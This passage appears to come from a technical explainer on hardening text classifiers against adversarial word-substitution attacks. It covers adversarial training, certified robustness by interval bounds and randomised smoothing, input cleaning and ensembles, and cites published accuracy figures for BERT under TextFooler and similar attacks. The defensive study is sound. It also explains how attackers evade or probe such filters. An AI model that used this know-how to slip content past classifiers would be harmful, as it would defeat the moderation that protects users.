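Repeated answers can cause errors if the system acts on them. The headline with all four swaps has an overlap of only 0.27 with the original, so it gets a new answer, "not business". Restoring "bank" raises the true confidence to 0.525, so the classifier would correctly label the text "business". But this text has an overlap of 0.75 with the fully swapped version, so the detector repeats the wrong label. The owner should use repeated answers only for what the user sees, and let the classifier's new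 label decide what happens to the text. This works when the user can't observe the decision, but a spammer with a test account would see whether the message arrived.

If the store holds queries from different users, a refusal or a repeated answer can also reveal that someone else submitted a similar text. A financial journalist could submit a made-up merger announcement and learn from the response that a company had already tested a draft of the real one.

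The store is also a privacy risk. Chen and colleagues warn against keeping users' queries longer than necessary, and store vectors instead of images partly for that reason. Blacklight's hashes are harder to reverse, but they would protect short texts less well than images. A thief could hash likely phrases, such as a company's name followed by "files for bankruptcy", and look for matches in the stolen store. Adding a secret key to the hash would prevent this unless the thief also had the key. Deleting entries sooner limits what a thief can learn, but it also shortens the time an attacker has to wait for earlier queries to be deleted.

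## Training and certifying a more robust classifier

Keeping the model secret, returning less information per query and limiting the number of queries only make adversarial texts harder to find. The owner can also change the classifier itself so that fewer altered texts fool it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial texts with their correct labels. It works as a loop:

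1. Train the classifier on ordinary texts.
2. Attack it, starting from training texts whose topics are known.
3. Label each adversarial text with the topic of its original and add it to the training data.
4. Retrain the classifier, then attack the new version.

Suppose the owner of the invented classifier adds "Lender earnings lifts stock in third quarter" to the training data as business news, and retraining raises the weight of "earnings" from 0.3 to 0.8. The headline's total rises from −0.1 to 0.4. Even with all four swaps the total is 0.1, so the permitted swaps can no longer disguise this headline. But the shorter headline "Bank profit lifts shares" has a total of 1.9 before any swaps, and "Lender earnings lifts stock" still gets −0.1, so the owner has to find that version in the next round of the loop.

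The third step assumes that the attack did not change the text's topic. If its swaps turned a business story into one about ice hockey, the owner trains the classifier on a wrong label.

Retraining doesn't have to hurt accuracy on ordinary texts. *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* (2021) added adversarial texts to the training data of a genre classifier. Accuracy rose significantly on one English test collection but didn't improve on another, made up of LiveJournal posts. The quality of the attack mattered more than the number of adversarial texts it produced.

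### Training on shifted embeddings

Running a full attack on every training text takes a lot of computation, and it prepares the classifier only for that attack's substitutes. The owner can instead shift the embeddings directly, without looking for real words. If v(x) stands for the embeddings of text x, y for its correct topic and L for the loss, training minimises the sum over all texts of

max L(f(v(x) + δ), y), for shifts δ no larger than ε.

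The inner maximum is the attack, which moves the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss fastest, usually to points that correspond to no word. The method needs no list of synonyms, so the owner doesn't have to guess which list an attacker will use.

Finding the worst shift normally takes several gradient steps per text. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, found that a single step pointed the same way as several steps in more than 90% of the embedding's dimensions. Using one step instead of five reduces the backward passes through the network from six to two, including the one that updates the model, so they could train for 30 rounds in the time the older method needed for 10. The table gives BERT's accuracy on AG News.

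| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on shifted embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| TextFooler | 20.5% | 62.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 6.5% | 48.0% |
| TextBugger | 42.7% | 63.6% |
| GBDA, which uses the weights | 0.4% | 26.5% |

The training used none of these attacks, so the gains aren't limited to texts the classifier has already seen. TextFooler also needed 506 queries per story instead of 372. But an attacker with the weights can still fool the hardened classifier on about 72% of the stories it would otherwise get right, so owners who train this way still have good reason to keep the weights secret.

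The size of the shift matters greatly. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested 11 defences on AG News. In every test, the attacker could change up to 30% of a story's words and choose from 50 substitutes for each. FreeLB, a method that trains on small shifts, had been designed mainly to improve ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues removed its limit on the size of the shift, took more gradient steps and called the result FreeLB++.

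| Training | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

Larger shifts added about 20 points against TextFooler but none against BERT-Attack, so an owner who tested only against TextFooler would have overestimated the improvement.

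These results come from BERT, a small model by current standards, and larger models needed fewer adversarial texts in Howe and colleagues' experiments.

### What a stronger search finds

A failed attack may have missed a change that would fool the classifier. If the set of permitted changes is small enough, a tester can check robustness exactly by trying every combination. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, using small character-level convolutional networks that classified AG News stories. They allowed up to two typos per story, each replacing a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard, which produced as many as 260,282 versions of a single story.

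| Training | No typos | Typos chosen by HotFlip | Worst of all permitted typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| Random typos added | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |

Adversarial training held up fairly well here, with the classifier losing about four points when the exhaustive search replaced the attack used in training. It did much worse on film-review sentences with up to three typos. The adversarially trained classifier was correct on 74.9% of those sentences under HotFlip, but on only 25.8% when Huang and colleagues tried every combination of typos. One typo that HotFlip missed changed "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times".

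Nobody can try every combination of synonyms in a news story. The alternative is to prove that none of them works.

### A certificate for the invented headline

A certificate is a proof that no change from a stated set can alter a given text's label. For the invented headline, the proof requires only addition. The total starts at 2.4, and the four permitted swaps lower it by 1.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3.

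| Swaps allowed | Largest possible drop | Lowest possible total | Can the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | No |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | No |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.1 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.8 | −0.4 | Yes |

No two permitted swaps can change the label, even if the attacker has the weights, sends a million queries or reads the proof, so the owner can publish the proof without weakening this guarantee.

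The proof covers only the swaps on the list. "Equities" isn't on it and, like most words, has a weight of 0 in this classifier. "Bank earnings lifts equities in third quarter" differs from the original by two words and has a total of −0.3, so the label changes. If the owner adds "equities" to the list, the largest drop from two swaps becomes 2.7, and the certificate then covers only one swap. A longer list makes the guarantee more realistic, but the guarantee then holds for fewer changes.

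A certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of texts whose label is both correct and certified.

### Interval bounds

In a neural network, the effects of word swaps can't simply be added together, but the owner can still calculate limits on them. Suppose the first number in the embedding is 0.8 for "shares" and 0.3 for "stock". Whichever word the attacker chooses, that number lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The owner records such a range for every number at every position. To find the highest value a unit in the next layer can reach, the owner uses the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative one. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for each topic's final score. If the lowest possible score for the correct topic is above the highest possible score for every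 other topic, the label is certified.

The computed ranges can be wider than the true ones. Suppose one unit is 1 for "shares" and 0 for "stock", and another unit is the reverse. Their sum is always 1, but the method uses only each unit's range, 0 to 1, so its range for the sum includes 0, which no text produces. These errors accumulate, and for an ordinarily trained network the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything. The owner therefore has to train the network to keep the ranges narrow, by adding the loss at the worst scores within them to the ordinary loss.

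In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) applied this to film reviews. An attacker could replace each word with any of up to eight similar words, so the median review had 10^31 possible versions. Their best network, which was convolutional, had a certified accuracy of 74.2%. A genetic attack reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so its accuracy against the best possible attack is between 74.2% and 75.0%. With ordinary training, the same network was correct on 7.9% of reviews under attack. Training on randomly altered reviews raised this only to 35.2%, because random swaps rarely include the most damaging combination.

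Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, and each round of training took two to four times as long. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, whereas the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same texts.

When the attack fooled the certifiably trained network, that network had been more than 70% confident in the original label only 14% of the time, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. An owner who sends low-confidence texts to a reviewer would therefore catch many of the texts that are easiest to disguise.

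Huang and colleagues' network, trained with interval bounds, correctly classified 87.1% of AG News stories whatever two typos the attacker chose, 5.5 points better than adversarial training. Its accuracy without typos was 87.6%, compared with 89.5% for ordinary training. The paper tested synonym substitutions only on film reviews.

Both papers used networks with few layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and obtained no usable certificate, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers.

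### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It makes many randomly altered copies of the incoming text, classifies each one and returns the most frequent label. Changing a few words of the text affects only some of the copies, which limits how many votes can change.

#### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes the copies by replacing each word with one chosen at random from a set of up to 100 related words. A word and its synonym have similar sets. The overlap, or share of words the two sets have in common, determines how much swapping the word for its synonym can change the result.

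Suppose 95% of the random copies of the invented headline get the label "business", and the two lowest overlaps among its words are 0.7 and 0.8. If the attacker swaps both words, the share of "business" votes can fall by at most

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

That leaves at least 51%, still a majority, so the label is certified for two swaps. If a third swap has an overlap of 0.9, the possible fall grows to 0.496 and the guaranteed share drops to 45%, which is too low to certify the label. With more than two topics, the top topic's lead over the runner-up has to be more than twice the possible fall.

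The 95% is an estimate from a sample of copies. In this example the estimate must be accurate to within one percentage point, which takes thousands of copies. The owner also accepts a small chance, such as 1%, that sampling error makes a certificate wrong.

With BERT, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of film reviews against an attacker who could swap every word. Ordinary BERT was 91% accurate, but TextFooler reduced this to 20.1%. The certified figure is so high partly because many words have few synonyms. When a small group of words is linked only to each other, they all share the same set, so the overlap is 1 and swapping them can't change the vote.

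On a second data set, from Amazon, a convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of only 24.92%. Results on the same film reviews also vary between papers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* compared its method with others, including SAFER, and the best of those certified about 69% of the reviews. Different synonym lists and settings could explain much of that gap.

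Larger sets make the vote more stable but the copies less faithful to the original text. Ye and colleagues tested different set sizes with a convolutional network on film reviews. Raising the maximum set size from 20 words to 100 increased certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2% and barely changed ordinary accuracy. At 1,000 words, ordinary accuracy fell from 88.1% to 67.5%, and certified accuracy also fell. *Text-CRS* (2023) refines the method by choosing closer synonyms more often instead of choosing them all equally often.

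As with the invented headline, the proof depends on the synonym list. Li and colleagues measured what happens on AG News when the owner and the attacker take their synonyms from different sources. Under TextFooler, SAFER classified 46.6% of stories correctly when it used the attacker's list and 31.8% when it used the owner's, not far above the 19.1% for undefended BERT. The gap between the two lists was large even though the attacker's list contained 73% of the owner's synonyms for the words that both covered.

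#### Random masking

RanMASK (2021) makes many copies of a text, hides a random selection of words in each, and takes the majority label. It needs no synonym list. Suppose each copy of a 43-word story shows the classifier only four words. If an attacker has replaced five words in the story, 60% of the copies show none of the replacements. A classifier that labels every copy of the original correctly will also label those copies correctly, so the right topic keeps its majority. With seven replaced words, only 48% of the copies are unaffected, and the majority is no longer guaranteed.

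This guarantee covers any replacement word, including "equities" and misspellings. It doesn't cover added or deleted words, because the calculation assumes that the remaining words are the same. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's results on AG News.

| Words hidden | Accuracy without attack | Replaced words covered by the proof, median |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
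| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

The guarantee covers five changed words, but TextFooler typically changes nine or ten in such a story, so the proof doesn't rule out the attacks that testers usually run. In Li and colleagues' tests, RanMASK classified 37.9% of stories correctly under TextFooler and 49.5% under BERT-Attack, the best result of any defence against that attack.

Smoothing also multiplies the computation needed to classify every text, attacked or not. Hoang and colleagues found that BERT took 75 seconds to classify a test set of film reviews, both with ordinary training and with FreeLB adversarial training. Smoothing with either RanMASK or SAFER increased the time to about 1,750 seconds.

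*RobustMask* (2025) extends the method to models that rank texts in search results, using random masking to certify that a few changed words can't distort the ranking.

#### Votes that hide the scores

The way a defence combines its predictions for altered copies of a text can make it look stronger than it is. SAFER can average the copies' scores or choose their most common label. Under the TextFooler attack, it classified 31.8% of AG News stories correctly with averaging and 78.6% with label counting. The same change raised RanMASK's accuracy from 21.5% to 68.6%, even when it hid only 5% of the words, which hardly changes a text.

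Li and colleagues attribute the jump to the attacker's search. When nearly all copies get the same label, a single swap doesn't change the count, so TextFooler stops trying to replace that word. Rounding the scores has the same effect. A tester should attack such a system with a label-only method before concluding that the vote makes it more robust.

### Cleaning the input

Another approach is to undo the attacker's changes before the text reaches the classifier. A spelling corrector turns "proift" back into "profit", which raises the invented headline's total from 1.0 back to 2.4. Character normalisation removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike characters with standard ones, for example changing a Cyrillic "о" in "profit" to a Latin "o". Both steps can run before any classifier without retraining it.

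Spelling correction fails when the typo is itself a word. The two changed letters in "Bark profit lifts shades in third quarter" lower its total to −0.1 but create no spelling errors. Correction can also damage ordinary texts by changing unfamiliar company names into common words, and replacing every Cyrillic letter would garble a Russian quotation.

Little evidence supports cleaning alone. Swenor and Kalita combined spelling correction with other random changes, so their results don't show how much the correction contributed.

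The owner could also give synonyms such as "shares", "stock" and "equities" a single code, so that an attacker would gain nothing by swapping them, but chains of near-synonyms can make the groups too broad. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, Jia and colleagues found that such chains joined 19,122 words into one group, which included both "good" and "bad". Topic words could merge in the same way, through links such as "shares", "portions" and "servings". The owner would therefore have to keep the groups small and accept that they miss many substitutes.

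### Combining different classifiers

Smoothing combines one model's predictions on many copies of a text. An owner can also combine models that make different mistakes, such as one that processes whole words and one that processes characters. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, texts that fooled word-based models seldom fooled character-based ones. If a gambling filter holds a post when either model flags it, the character-based model would catch most texts that an attacker had prepared against the word-based one.

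An attacker who can query the combined filter will search for a text that fools both of its models, much as SEP-Attack searches against several substitutes at once. Combining models makes that search harder but doesn't guarantee that it fails. A certificate for one model carries over to the combined filter. If that model is certain to flag every permitted version of a post, the combined filter is too, however weak the other model is.

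Defences of different kinds can also reinforce each other. Hoang and colleagues added AdvFooler's internal noise to a BERT classifier trained with FreeLB, which raised its accuracy under attack by TextFooler from 49.9% to 63.2% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered text by half a point. Averaging the results of repeated queries would remove part of the gain, but the attacker in that test didn't do this.

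The rule for combining the models also determines the number of false alarms. Suppose each model wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 ordinary posts, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Models the attacker has to fool | Ordinary posts held |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1,000 |
| Either of two models | 2 | 1,990 |
| At least two of three models | 2 | About 30 |

The majority rule's large advantage is probably overstated, because models trained on similar posts tend to share errors. If all three models made exactly the same mistakes, the rule would hold 1,000 ordinary posts, and one text could fool all of them.

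### What hardening costs on ordinary texts

A loss of two or three points in accuracy on ordinary texts can outweigh a gain of twenty points under attack, because most texts aren't attacks. Suppose a news service classifies 100,000 ordinary stories a day, plus 100 that attackers have altered with TextFooler. By Li and colleagues' figures, replacing ordinary BERT with RanMASK would correct the labels of about 19 altered stories but misfile 2,800 more ordinary ones. FreeLB++ would correct about 32 altered stories and 600 ordinary ones. RanMASK is worth using only where misclassifying an altered text does far more harm than misclassifying an ordinary one, or where the owner needs a proof of robustness.

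Accuracy over four topics also does not show which way the errors go. For a yes-or-no filter, the owner should separately measure how many ordinary texts the hardened version flags. The simplest way to harden the invented classifier is to lower its threshold from 0 to −0.5. The headline with all four swaps has a total of −0.4, so it would count as business again. But "Singer shares holiday photos" also has a total of −0.4, because "shares" has the same weight there as in a report on the stock market. Any threshold that catches the disguised headline therefore also flags the one about the singer. Telling them apart requires a classifier that uses the surrounding words.
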